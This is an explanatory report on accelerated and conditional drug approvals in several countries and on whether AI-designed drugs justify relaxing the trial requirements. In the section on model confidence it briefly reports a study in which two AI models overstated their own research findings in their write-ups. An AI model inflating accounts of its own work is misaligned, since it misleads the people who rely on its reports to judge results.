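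Several advisers noted that two conflicting trials do not prove that a drug is useless. Regulators still have to decide what to do when nobody knows whether a drug works. A patient who buys an FDA-approved drug reasonably assumes that someone has shown it to work. Makena also had known risks, including blood clots and allergic reactions. The FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the agency had never before formally forced out a drug approved on promising early data. The FDA had revoked bevacizumab's breast cancer indication in 2011, but that drug stayed on sale for other cancers.

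### Duchenne drugs that outlasted their trials

Sarepta Therapeutics sells four drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA approved the first, eteplirsen, in 2016 although it raised dystrophin to less than 1% of the normal level. Sarepta missed the deadline for confirmatory results, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that it still sells the drug. The FDA later approved two similar drugs, Vyondys 53 in late 2019 and Amondys 45 in early 2021, for boys with other mutations.

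The confirmatory trial for those two drugs, ESSENCE, took nine years. In November 2025 Sarepta announced that the trial had missed its main goal. After 96 weeks, boys on the drugs climbed a four-step staircase about 0.05 steps per second faster than boys on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial also missed its most important secondary goals, according to NeurologyLive (2026).

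Sarepta responded by asking the FDA to convert both approvals to regular ones. According to Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs*, the company's main argument was that the pandemic had made many boys miss doses. When the company looked only at boys treated outside the worst of the pandemic, the difference doubled. Missed doses could well hide a real effect, but the company chose this analysis after the trial, and the result still fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

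Doug Ingram, then the company's chief executive, also told investors that the FDA had required withdrawals only when "no relevant analysis" found sufficient evidence of benefit. If regulators applied that standard, few drugs would fail it. A useless drug has the usual 1 in 40 chance of succeeding by luck in any one analysis, so a company that runs 20 independent analyses has about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds.

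In June 2026 the FDA agreed to review the two applications, and it aims to decide by 28 February 2027, according to *FDA Accepts sNDAs to Review Traditional Approval* (2026), an announcement by PPMD, a patient organisation for Duchenne. Both drugs remain on sale, and by the target date Vyondys will have been on the market for more than seven years.

Sarepta's fourth drug, the gene therapy Elevidys, won accelerated approval in June 2023 for boys aged four and five who could walk. Its confirmatory trial, EMBARK, was already under way and produced results quickly, so this case shows what can go wrong even when the evidence arrives on time. EMBARK missed its main endpoint, and FDA reviewers concluded that the data did "not provide substantial evidence of effectiveness", according to a memo quoted by MedCity News. Citeline's *Déjà Vu* reports that Peter Marks, who ran the agency's centre for biological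 products, overruled them.

Some evidence supported Marks. Boys who received Elevidys got up from the floor and walked ten metres faster than those on placebo, and the differences reported in an FDA memo look too large to be due to chance alone. But the researchers had not designed the trial to draw conclusions from those measures. The trial also could not settle the question later, because the boys on placebo received Elevidys after a year, which ended the randomised comparison.

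In June 2024 Marks granted regular approval for boys aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. The accelerated approval had less support, because the randomised trials had included no boys who could not walk. Two boys in that group later died of acute liver failure, according to the FDA (2025). Sarepta stopped treating such patients in June 2025, and in July the FDA asked it to halt all shipments.

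Parents protested, and after about a week the FDA let deliveries resume for boys who could walk. Kaltenboeck and colleagues blame part of the uproar on the agency's decision to demand a halt instead of following its own withdrawal procedure. In November 2025 the FDA limited the label to patients who can walk and added its strongest safety warning.

Families understandably fought for the drug, because Duchenne destroys muscle that does not grow back, and a boy who waits for a better trial may lose the ability to walk before it ends. A regulator that approves a drug for such a disease should expect the same resistance if the drug later fails. It should therefore settle what will count as failure before the drug goes on sale.

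### Ocaliva and Pepaxto

In 2016, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Ocaliva, a drug for primary biliary cholangitis, which slowly destroys the bile ducts in the liver. In the confirmatory trial, patients on the drug did no better than those on placebo on a combined measure that included deaths and liver transplants. Some patients in the placebo group had left to take Ocaliva on prescription, which made the comparison harder to interpret. When the company compared patients on the drug with untreated people in medical records, the drug appeared to help.

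Unlike Makena, Ocaliva had one result in its favour, though from a weaker kind of study. There were also reports of serious liver injury. In 2024 the FDA's advisers voted that the data did not support regular approval, and the agency refused to grant it. But the FDA left the accelerated approval in place while it considered more data. In 2025 it found further safety problems and asked the company, Intercept, to withdraw the drug. Intercept agreed. European regulators had recommended revoking their own approval a year earlier.

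A drug can therefore stay on the market after regulators refuse to convert its approval. American doctors could prescribe Ocaliva for about a year after its maker had tried and failed to prove that it worked. Kaltenboeck and colleagues call it an open question whether the drug should have stayed available. Patients had few other options, and a slower process gave them and their doctors time to prepare. But a year is a long time to keep prescribing a drug that may be damaging the organ it is supposed to protect.

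The multiple myeloma drug Pepaxto was the first to go through the faster withdrawal procedure that Congress created in 2022. The FDA completed the withdrawal seven months after proposing it, compared with 30 months for Makena and 11 for bevacizumab. Companies have formally contested only these three withdrawals.

The seven-month figure makes the system look slightly faster than it was, because it counts only from the formal proposal. The FDA had warned in July 2021 that patients taking Pepaxto in its confirmatory trial were dying sooner than those on the comparison drug, but did not propose withdrawal until two years later. The company had stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in October 2021, so few patients were at risk during the proceedings. The FDA has not yet used the new procedure on a drug that still earns its company money and that patients want to keep taking.

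### What the 2022 reform changed

Congress created the new procedure in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which it passed in December 2022 after the dispute over aducanumab. The act made four main changes to accelerated approval.

1. **Starting the trial.** The FDA may require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug.
2. **Reporting.** Companies must report on the trial's progress every 180 days instead of once a year.
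3. **Withdrawal.** The FDA no longer has to hold the kind of public hearing that took two years to arrange for Makena. The company gets an explanation, a meeting and a written appeal, and the public can comment. The company can ask for an advisory committee if none has already considered the matter.
4. **Coordination.** A council within the FDA oversees how the agency uses accelerated approval.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA said that for a trial to count as "under way," the company must have started enrolling patients, have a realistic completion date, and show enough progress to meet it. The FDA will make exceptions only in limited circumstances.

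Parikh and colleagues think that requiring companies only to start enrolment before approval is too weak. A single patient in the trial would satisfy the requirement, and patients begin switching to prescriptions on the day of approval. They recommend that companies enrol 25% of the participants before approval. The FDA has moved in this direction for cancer drugs, advising companies to complete all or much of the enrolment before approval when the trial will use the same kind of patients the drug would be approved to treat.

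Conversions and withdrawals have both sped up in recent years. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six cancer indications withdrawn between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since then. They also cite an analysis in which the average time to conversion for cancer drugs fell from 4.3 years for 1992–2013 to 2.3 years for 2014–2024, while the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2.

Those averages overstate the improvement because they are missing the slowest recent cases. A drug approved in 2020 cannot yet have taken nine years to leave the market. The new law also cannot account for all of the real improvement. The FDA began pressing companies to withdraw failed cancer drugs in 2021, before Congress acted, and most companies agreed without contesting the request. Gilead, for example, withdrew the bladder cancer indication for Trodelvy after the confirmatory trial showed no gain in survival.

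Doctors have been slower than companies to respond to failed trials. Parikh and colleagues studied five cancer indications that the FDA or the company later withdrew. Before the withdrawals, 26% of eligible patients who started treatment received one of these drugs, whose benefit was never confirmed. Prescribing stayed high after the failed trials were published and fell only after formal withdrawal. A regulator deciding whether to withdraw an indication therefore cannot count on published trial failures to protect patients in the meantime.

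The HHS inspector general remains concerned about how the FDA uses its discretion. In a later review of 24 accelerated approvals, the inspector general criticised three that the FDA granted despite objections from its own reviewers or outside advisers. Two of those drugs have since left the market, and the third's confirmatory trial is late. According to Pharmacy Times (2025), the inspector general asked for clearer rules on when the FDA's new council must give advice, but the FDA agreed only to keep better records of its meetings with companies.

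### Europe's yearly renewals

At each yearly renewal of a European conditional approval, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) checks whether the benefits still outweigh the risks and whether the promised studies are on schedule. On paper this is stricter than the American system.

In practice regulators have usually renewed conditional approvals. When the EMA reviewed the scheme's first ten years, it counted 30 of them. It had converted 11 to standard approvals, typically after about four years, and 17 were still conditional. Companies had withdrawn the other two for commercial reasons. The EMA had not revoked any. That could mean it had chosen the drugs well, but it was too early to tell because more than half the approvals were still conditional.

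Translarna, PTC Therapeutics' drug for boys whose Duchenne comes from one type of mutation, was a test of the system. The drug's first placebo-controlled trial missed its main endpoint. The EMA's committee initially recommended against approval, then changed its mind on appeal, and Translarna went on sale in 2014. A second trial missed its main endpoint in 2015. The EMA renewed the approval anyway and asked for a third trial, which also missed its main endpoint when the results came out in 2022.

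In September 2023 the committee recommended against another renewal. PTC appealed and lost. The European Commission, which makes the final decision, usually follows the committee, but this time it asked the committee to reconsider the evidence, including records of boys treated outside trials. The committee reached the same conclusion twice more, and the Commission ended the approval in March 2025. It noted that individual countries could still let patients continue treatment.

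Translarna stayed on the market for more than ten years, nearly as long as Makena, even though its approval expired every twelve months. An expiry date does little to remove a failed drug if the regulator can renew the approval after a failed trial and ask for another trial. Each renewal also increases the number of families who depend on the drug, which makes the next renewal harder to refuse.

### Japan's approvals on presumed benefit

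Japan's time-limited approvals for cell and gene therapies are the closest precedent for approving products because they look promising. Companies do not have to show a convincing effect, even on a surrogate endpoint, and the trials have often been tiny.

HeartSheet was among the first. Surgeons took muscle cells from a patient's thigh, grew them into thin sheets and placed them on the failing heart. Its manufacturer, Terumo, won a five-year approval in 2015 after a trial with seven patients and no comparison group. It then had to compare treated patients with similar patients who had not received the sheets. Recruitment was slow, and the government extended the deadline. In 2024 an expert panel concluded that the company had not shown a benefit, and HeartSheet left the market almost nine years after its approval.

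Collategene, a gene therapy from AnGes, was supposed to heal ulcers in patients with severely blocked leg arteries. Japan approved it in 2019 for five years. The follow-up study did not reproduce the earlier results, and in 2024 AnGes withdrew its application for full approval. HeartSheet and Collategene were the first two products to reach the end of the process, and both failed.

The evidence for Stemirac caused the most controversy. Doctors grow stem cells from the bone marrow of a patient with a new spinal cord injury and infuse them back a few weeks later. In the trial, 12 of 13 patients improved by at least one grade on a standard scale of disability. But the trial had no comparison group, and many people recover some movement in the months after such an injury, so nobody could say how many of the 12 would have improved anyway. Japan approved Stemirac in December 2018 and gave its maker,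 Nipro, seven years to show that it works.

Japan has kept the scheme despite these failures. In early 2026 it granted conditional approvals to the first two products made from induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells, adult cells reprogrammed so that they can grow into almost any tissue. One, from Cuorips, is a sheet of heart muscle cells for patients with heart failure. The other, from Sumitomo Pharma, replaces the dopamine-producing brain cells that people with Parkinson's disease lose. Their trials had eight and seven patients, respectively.

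There are better biological reasons to expect a benefit from the iPS products than there were for HeartSheet. HeartSheet used cells from leg muscle, which cannot turn into heart muscle, whereas the new sheets contain heart cells. The Parkinson's treatment replaces the type of cell that has died. An AI company would offer a similar case, with a convincing account of why its product should work but little proof that it does. But HeartSheet's developers also had a plausible account, and seven or eight patients are too few to show whether such an account is right.

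The Japanese record is small, and two failures do not prove that most such products fail. Cell therapies are also harder to test than pills, because a placebo may require surgery. The scheme has one clear advantage over the American and European ones, which is that the company has to prove its case when the term ends, so the government does not have to build one against it. Neither HeartSheet nor Collategene needed a withdrawal battle like Makena's. The scheme's weakness was how long it allowed before anyone had to decide.

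Kaltenboeck's interviewees unanimously rejected approving drugs on safety alone. Insurers might refuse to pay, so only wealthy patients would get the drugs, and companies would have little reason to find out whether they worked. Japan avoids the insurance problem because its public insurance covers conditionally approved therapies, so the public paid for HeartSheet and Collategene while their makers tested them.

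### China's short list of overdue trials

China has the best figures for on-time confirmation. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) examined cancer drugs that won early approval in China or the United States on trials with no comparison group. By August 2025, China had 78 such approvals awaiting confirmation, of which 4 (5%) were overdue, compared with 18 of 67 (27%) in the United States.

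| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals studied | 161 | 105 |
| Converted to regular approval | 71 | 25 |
| Withdrawn | 23 | 2 |
| Awaiting confirmation | 67 | 78 |
| Of those, overdue | 18 | 4 |
| Average time to conversion | 3.8 years | 2.3 years |

China sets tighter deadlines than the FDA. It gave companies more than five years in only 3% of cases with published terms, while the FDA did so in 34%. Short deadlines may encourage companies to move faster, but they are also easier to miss, which makes the low number of overdue trials more impressive.

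Other differences make the Chinese record look better than it is. Most of the approvals date from 2020 or later, so many of the deadlines have not arrived. Many of the drugs had also been shown to work abroad before they reached China. Among 38 indications that both countries approved early, the Chinese approval came three years later on average, and by then the company might already have had American or international results.

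A company can also meet a Chinese deadline with weaker evidence. Of the 69 Chinese approvals with published terms, 67 did not specify which endpoint the confirmatory trial should use, and almost half did not require randomisation. The FDA named an endpoint in about three quarters of cases. A trial that finishes on time but measures only tumour shrinkage, as the first trial did, does not show whether the drug helps patients live longer or feel better.

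### Terms that make follow-up work

If a regulator is willing to let the company in the example start selling its drug after the 150-patient trial, the record suggests the regulator should set several conditions first.

The full trial should already be enrolling patients when sales begin, and preferably be well advanced. Under the 25% rule that Parikh and colleagues propose, 500 of the 2,000 patients would have to join before sales began. Patients outside the trial would wait longer for the drug, perhaps several months. But the company would be much less likely to have to look abroad for trial patients who could not buy the drug, as the makers of Makena did.

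The approval letter should also describe the trial in detail. Parikh and colleagues examined 181 sets of FDA requirements for cancer drugs. Only 26% specified how many patients to enrol, and only 30% specified how long to follow them. When the FDA did specify a feature, companies complied more than 99% of the time, so a regulator can get a better trial by asking for one. The letter should specify the main endpoint and which result would count as failure. This would stop a company from choosing a more favourable measure after seeing the data, as Sarepta did with its analysis of boys who had avoided the pandemic.

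The approval should expire on a fixed date unless the company has shown a benefit. Japan's system rightly puts the burden of proof on the company, but its seven-year limit is far too long for the company in the example, whose trial should take three years. A four-year limit would leave a year for delays and the regulator's review. The regulator could extend the deadline for a trial that is close to finishing, but Translarna shows why it should not do so after a failed trial merely because the company offers to run another.

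If the trial fails before the expiry date, the regulator should act at once. Parikh and colleagues want it to begin withdrawal within six months unless there is a compelling reason to wait. Patients who believe the drug is helping them could keep receiving it from the company under supervision, but no new patients could start it.

Finally, insurers can reduce the company's incentive to delay. After the FDA approved aducanumab, Medicare decided to cover anti-amyloid antibodies only if more evidence was collected. An insurer could also pay a low price until the trial results are in and a higher one if the trial succeeds, so the company would earn more by finishing it. But small companies like Stealth may need the early revenue to run the trial at all. For them, a public grant or loan for the trial would be safer than letting sales begin without one.

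## How much AI design says about whether a drug will work

Strict follow-up terms limit the damage when a drug on sale turns out not to work. The regulator also needs to know how often that will happen. At the usual success rates, a drug that has passed phase 2 has a 53% chance of winning approval. The company in the example thinks its drug has a much better chance because an AI model designed it. It is asking the regulator to accept a higher prior probability, or prior, for its drug.

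There is little evidence that drugs designed by AI are more likely to work than other drugs. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on 18 November 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. A few dozen such drugs have finished early trials, and one has finished phase 3.

### What "AI-designed" covers

Most drugs work by acting on a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. A company can use AI to choose the target, to design a molecule that acts on it, or to predict how the molecule will behave in the body. Companies call a drug "AI-designed" if AI did any of these jobs. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that the label covers both drugs for which AI only helped find a starting molecule and drugs for which AI guided the whole search.

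Better design can stop a drug from breaking down too quickly or interfering with other proteins, but a well-designed molecule still fails if it acts on the wrong target, as in Epstein and Niazi's Alzheimer's example.

The table lists some of the best-known candidates. A target counts as proven if an approved drug for the same disease already acts on it.

| Drug and disease | What the software contributed | Proven target? | Status in December 2026 |
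|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Helped design the molecule | Yes | Awaiting an FDA decision |
| GB-0895, severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Yes | In two phase 3 trials |
| Rentosertib, lung scarring | Chose the target and designed the molecule | No | In phase 3 |
| REC-994, malformed blood vessels in the brain | Matched an existing compound to the disease | No | Dropped |
| VRG50635, the nerve disease ALS | Identified the target | No | Dropped after an early trial |
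| SGR-2921, leukaemia | Helped design the molecule | No | Dropped after two deaths |

Both drugs with proven targets have reached at least phase 3, while three of the four with unproven targets have been dropped. These six famous cases are not a random sample, but ordinary drugs would probably show the same pattern.

### Zasocitinib and the value of a known target

Zasocitinib is a pill that blocks the protein TYK2. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it by using physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and later sold it to the drug maker Takeda. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Nimbus's research president, Peter Tummino, would not call zasocitinib the "first AI-approved drug" because the compound dates from 2020.

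Whether or not it counts as AI-designed, zasocitinib worked in Takeda's two phase 3 trials, which enrolled 693 and 1,108 patients with moderate to severe psoriasis. After 16 weeks, about 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo and 30% to 32% on apremilast, an older pill, according to AJMC (2026). More than 90% of patients who responded were still benefiting at week 60. The FDA is expected to decide on approval in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

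Evidence unrelated to AI already gave good reason to expect this result. People who inherit a less active form of TYK2 are less likely to develop psoriasis, and in 2022 the FDA had approved another TYK2 pill, deucravacitinib, for the same disease.

The comparison with deucravacitinib is more informative about the design. In a 16-week trial that HCPLive (2026) reported in June, zasocitinib cleared patients' skin better than the older drug. Both drugs act on the same protein, so the difference probably lies in the molecules. This is the best evidence so far that computational design can produce a better molecule, but it doesn't show whether AI can choose targets.

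A drug designed with similar methods, but for a less certain target, failed. Nimbus had developed zasocitinib with Schrödinger, a company that makes molecular simulation software. Schrödinger also used its software to design its own leukaemia drug, SGR-2921, but halted the programme in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths, according to IntuitionLabs.

### Rentosertib's 71 patients

Rentosertib is a better test of what Amodei and Hassabis have in mind, because AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually fills the lungs. Insilico Medicine's software ranked a protein called TNIK as the most promising target. Cancer researchers already knew the protein, but nobody had tried blocking it to treat fibrosis. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the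 company went from finding the target to choosing a molecule in about 18 months, then tested the drug for safety in 78 healthy people.

Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* describes the phase 2a trial that followed. Researchers at 22 sites in China randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo in a 12-week blinded comparison. They measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a deep breath.

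The 18 patients on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 186. The 17 on placebo lost 20, with an interval from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76. Existing drugs only slow the loss, so any gain is encouraging. But the difference between the groups is uncertain. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a difference of 119 millilitres, with a range from slightly below zero to about 250. The measure can also be noisy. Two patients, one on placebo and one on a lower dose, each had readings that differed by more than 600 millilitres between screening and the start of treatment.

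Side effects were manageable. Diarrhoea and liver abnormalities each affected 14.8% of patients on the drug, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, an account from PUMCH, the lead investigator's hospital.

Such a trial can't settle whether a drug works, as another drug for the same disease shows. Ziritaxestat, which was not designed by AI, also looked good in a 12-week phase 2a trial of 23 patients. Its makers then ran two phase 3 trials with about 1,300 patients and stopped them early. The drug had not slowed the loss of lung capacity.

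Rentosertib may do better. The first patient in its phase 3 trial received a dose in September 2026. The trial will compare the drug with placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres. It will be the first large test of a drug whose target and molecule both came from AI, and the main results are due around October 2029.

### The drugs that failed

Recursion, another AI drug company, photographs cells under many conditions and uses AI to look for compounds that make diseased cells look healthy. This led it to try REC-994 for cerebral cavernous malformation, a condition in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain can bleed. In a placebo-controlled trial of 62 patients, the drug was safe, and early brain scans suggested that the higher dose shrank the clusters. Longer follow-up did not confirm this, and in May 2025 Recursion dropped the drug, along with one for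 tumours of the nervous system and one for a gut infection.

These failures count against Recursion's way of matching drugs to diseases more than against AI design, because other researchers had discovered REC-994 and the tumour drug years earlier.

Several other AI drugs failed because of the biology. The review *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Exscientia stopped developing a cancer drug after a competitor's results suggested that blocking its target did little. BenevolentAI's lead drug, an eczema cream, was safe but did not relieve itching or inflammation. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) adds the failure of VRG50635, which Verge Genomics developed for ALS after AI identified the target.

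Development of DSP-1181, one of the first AI-designed molecules to enter human testing, ended after phase 1 despite a good safety record. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that companies stop developing drugs for many reasons, including competition and strategy. A count of failures therefore needs to record why each drug's development ended.

### What success in phase 1 shows

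The best-known count is in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024). By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs (88%) had succeeded in phase 1, compared with a usual rate of 52%, and 4 of 10 (40%) had succeeded in phase 2, compared with a usual rate of 29%.

A newer count supports the same conclusion. In *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, Roland (2026) reports that AI-enabled drugs at small companies had a phase 1 success rate of 75% over the latest three years, well above the rate for other drugs at similar companies. The two groups did about equally well in phase 2, and too few drugs had finished phase 3 to compare.

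| Count | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All drugs, 2011–2020 | 52% | 29% |
| Jayatunga and colleagues, to 2023 | 88% (21 of 24) | 40% (4 of 10) |
| Roland, latest three years | 75% | About the same as other drugs |

The phase 1 advantage is probably real. Even allowing for chance, Jayatunga's 21 of 24 implies a true success rate of at least 68%. The phase 2 figure could reflect a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, so we can't tell from it whether there is a large improvement.

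*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives the natural explanation for the difference. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, including whether people can tolerate it and how long it stays in the body. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether acting on the target helps patients. AI seems to have improved the molecules but not yet the choice of targets.

Even the phase 1 result may be partly due to the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes pursue well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Roland confirms that the largest group of programmes in the newer count used AI to design molecules for known targets. That count compares companies of similar size, but the AI companies' drugs may still have had easier targets. Many of the outcomes in Jayatunga's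 count also come from company disclosures, and companies announce successes sooner than failures.

If the advantage is real, and AI raises the phase 1 success rate to 75% but changes nothing else, the share of drugs that go from first human test to approval rises from 7.9% to 11.4%. Drug companies would gain substantially because they would waste less money on bad molecules. An unchanged phase 2 success rate would also answer the reasonable worry that AI was merely pushing weak drugs through phase 1, since more drugs should then have failed in phase 2.

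But the drug in the example has already finished phase 2, so the unusually high success rate of AI-designed drugs in phase 1 does not improve its chances from here. A regulator deciding whether to waive phase 3 needs to know how often AI-designed drugs succeed in phase 3, and almost none have entered it.

### Genetic evidence as a comparison

Researchers have measured the value of another kind of early evidence, human genetics, much more thoroughly. Some people are born with a variant of a gene that makes a protein more or less active. If those people get a disease more or less often than others, a drug that acts on the protein is more likely to affect the disease. One example is the protein TYK2 in psoriasis. Inheritance works somewhat like a randomised trial because people receive their variants largely by chance.

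*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) compared thousands of drug programmes with databases of links between genes and diseases. Drugs whose targets had genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to go from phase 1 to approval as drugs whose targets had none. The advantage was larger when researchers were more confident that they had found the right gene. It was largest in phases 2 and 3, where AI-designed drugs have not yet shown an advantage.

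If drugs without genetic support succeed about 8% of the time, a ratio of 2.6 gives a success rate of about 21% for drugs with it. So roughly four in five drugs fail even with genetic support, one of the best predictors available before human testing. The ratio covers the whole route from phase 1, and part of the advantage is in getting through the earlier phases, which a drug at the end of phase 2 has already done. The regulator therefore can't multiply that drug's 53% chance by 2.6, which would give more than 100%.

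Genetic support is accepted as evidence because researchers could count the failures as well as the successes across many companies and diseases. Drugs with genetic support still go through large trials. Takeda tested zasocitinib in 1,801 patients even though the drug had both genetic support and an approved predecessor.

AI companies may also be using this evidence already. A model trained on genetic data will tend to choose targets with genetic support. A regulator that raised the prior once for that support and again because an AI model chose the target would be counting the same evidence twice.

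### What a dozen successes would prove

Hassabis suggested that regulators might start to trust AI models after perhaps a dozen AI drugs had come through the full process. Suppose twelve drugs enter human trials and all twelve win approval. If each had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of all twelve succeeding would be *p*¹². This is about 5% when *p* is 78%, and smaller when *p* is lower, so statisticians would say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least 78%.

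That would be a very large improvement on 7.9%, and it is a cautious figure. Someone who started with no view about the success rate would give the thirteenth drug about a 93% chance of working.

The result depends heavily on counting every failure. The table shows how the lower bound changes.

| Successes | Failures | True success rate is at least (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 78% |
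| 12 | 1 | 68% |
| 12 | 2 | 61% |
| 12 | 12 | 32% |
| 36 | 0 | 92% |

If the dozen includes the two failures, leaving ten successes, the bound falls to 56%. The last row covers the "few dozen" drugs in the other version of Hassabis's remark.

Without a count of failures, a dozen approvals of AI-designed drugs would be almost no evidence that AI design makes drugs more likely to work. At the ordinary success rate, about 150 drugs entering trials would produce twelve approvals. By 2023, 75 AI-discovered drugs had already entered trials, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. The industry could therefore reach a dozen approvals even if its AI-designed drugs were no better than other drugs. To count the failures, a regulator could require companies to register every AI-designed drug before its first human test and to say what the AI did.

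The twelve drugs would also have to resemble the thirteenth. Results from twelve pills like zasocitinib, all aimed at proven targets, would be weak evidence about whether an Alzheimer's drug with a new target would work. If several of the twelve acted on the same protein, they would succeed or fail together, so the twelve would count as fewer than twelve separate tests.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the same model designed all the drugs, but companies replace their models far more often than drugs finish trials. A regulator could assume that a new version is at least as good as the old one. That is often reasonable, but the twelve drugs did not test that assumption.

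### Why a model's own confidence is not enough

The company in the example does not want to wait for results from a dozen drugs. Its model predicts with high confidence that this one will work, and the company wants the regulator to accept that confidence as the prior probability.

The AI model that designs a drug also predicts whether it will work, so one error can affect both. If the model has learned something false about the disease, it may choose the wrong target and predict with high confidence that a drug aimed at it will work. A second model trained on similar data may share the mistake.

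Choosing the best of many candidates creates another problem. Suppose half the variation in a model's scores reflects real differences between molecules and half is error. On average, the molecule with the highest score will then be only half as far above average as its score suggests, because the score is high partly through error. The more candidates the company screens, the more impressive the top score will look. A developer can correct for this only if it knows how large the errors are, and it needs trials to learn how large they are for predictions of benefit in patients.

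AI models have also exaggerated their own results in work that is much easier to check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (October 2026) asked two models to invent a method for training AI as good as a recent human one they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Epoch's researchers could detect this by measuring how well the methods performed, whereas the equivalent measurement for a drug is the trial that the company wants to skip.

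Models may still be able to predict trial results. In *Prediction of Clinical Trials Outcomes Based on Target Choice and Clinical Trial Design with Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Aliper, Kudrin and colleagues at Insilico published forecasts for several phase 2 trials before the results were known, which is the right way to test a model. Of the forecasts that could be scored, 79% were correct.

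But about 71% of drugs fail to move on from phase 2, so if these trials were typical, predicting failure every time would have achieved nearly the same accuracy as the model's 79%. A regulator also can't tell from an accuracy rate how far to trust a particular prediction. For that, the company needs to show that when its model gave drugs a 90% chance of success, about nine in ten succeeded.

### The case for newer models

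AI companies can reasonably object that much of this evidence is out of date. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and Insilico had chosen the molecule that became rentosertib by early 2021. Today's models are far more capable than the ones used for those drugs. Because trials take so long, the clinical record will always be several years behind the latest models. If a new model could pick the right targets, a regulator who relied only on that record would keep underestimating its drugs for most of a decade, and the delay would harm patients.

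The argument is serious, and the poor phase 2 results of older drugs do not refute it. But we can't tell from the new models' greater general ability how much better they predict what happens in patients. Teslo argues that AI systems for drug development learn mainly from laboratory and animal data, which capture human biology imperfectly, and that nobody should expect near-certain predictions without much more data from people. A more capable model may learn more from the same data, including the genetic data that Minikel's team used, but it can't work out facts about a disease that existing data neither contain nor imply.

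Back-testing a new model on old trials would not settle the question either, because the results may have been in its training data. Epoch AI ran into this problem with two newer models, which did better on its task but had training data that included the human method.

A company could test its model by forecasting the results of trials that are still running. Hundreds of phase 2 and phase 3 trials report results every year, mostly of drugs that AI had no part in designing. The company could give the regulator its model's predictions, sealed and dated, before the results come out. If the model gave 50 drugs a high chance of success and 45 of them succeeded, the regulator could be 95% confident that the true success rate for such drugs is at least 80%. The company could collect that evidence in two or three years, with one version of its model, instead of waiting for a dozen of its own drugs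 to be approved.

A model that forecasts other companies' drugs well might be less accurate on the company's own, since the company would have chosen those for their high scores. Still, a model that could predict which unfamiliar drugs will succeed in phase 3 would give a regulator much better grounds for a high prior than anything AI companies have offered so far. Without such a record, the regulator should give the company's drug about the same chance as any other drug leaving phase 2, a little over one in two. The estimate could be higher if the target is already proven, but mostly because of the target rather than the AI design.

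## Calculating how much evidence a strong prior can replace

A regulator who starts out more confident in a drug can accept weaker evidence and end up equally sure that it works. How much weaker the evidence can be depends on the size of the prior and the quality of the test.

### Updating the odds

A drug with a 10% chance of working has odds of 1 to 9. When the drug passes a test, the odds change by a simple rule:

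odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio equals the test's power (the chance that a drug that works will pass) divided by its false-positive rate (the chance that a useless drug will pass). A phase 3 trial with 90% power and the conventional false-positive rate of 2.5% has a likelihood ratio of 36.

Counting drugs gives the same answer. Of 1,000 drugs with a 10% prior, 100 work, and 90 of those pass the trial. Of the 900 useless drugs, 22 or 23 pass. So about 80% of the drugs that pass work. Passing a second independent trial multiplies the odds by 36 again and raises the figure to 99.3%.

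A surrogate endpoint is a weaker test. Suppose 90% of working drugs improve the surrogate, but so do 30% of useless ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. The table shows the chance that a drug works after it passes each kind of test.

| Prior | Surrogate test | One trial | Two independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 80% | 99.3% |
| 53% | 77% | 97.6% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 92% | 99.3% | 99.98% |

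The pass rates are assumptions, and the 30% is only an illustration. The middle row uses the share of drugs leaving phase 2 that are later approved as a stand-in for the share that work.

With these pass rates, raising the prior from 10% to 80% has exactly the same effect as one successful trial. AI companies are therefore right that a strong prior can justify less evidence. A company could establish a prior of about 80% with the sealed forecasts described earlier, if 45 of its 50 confident predictions came true. But the FDA already treats one pivotal trial as the norm, so the company in the example is asking to go from one trial to none.

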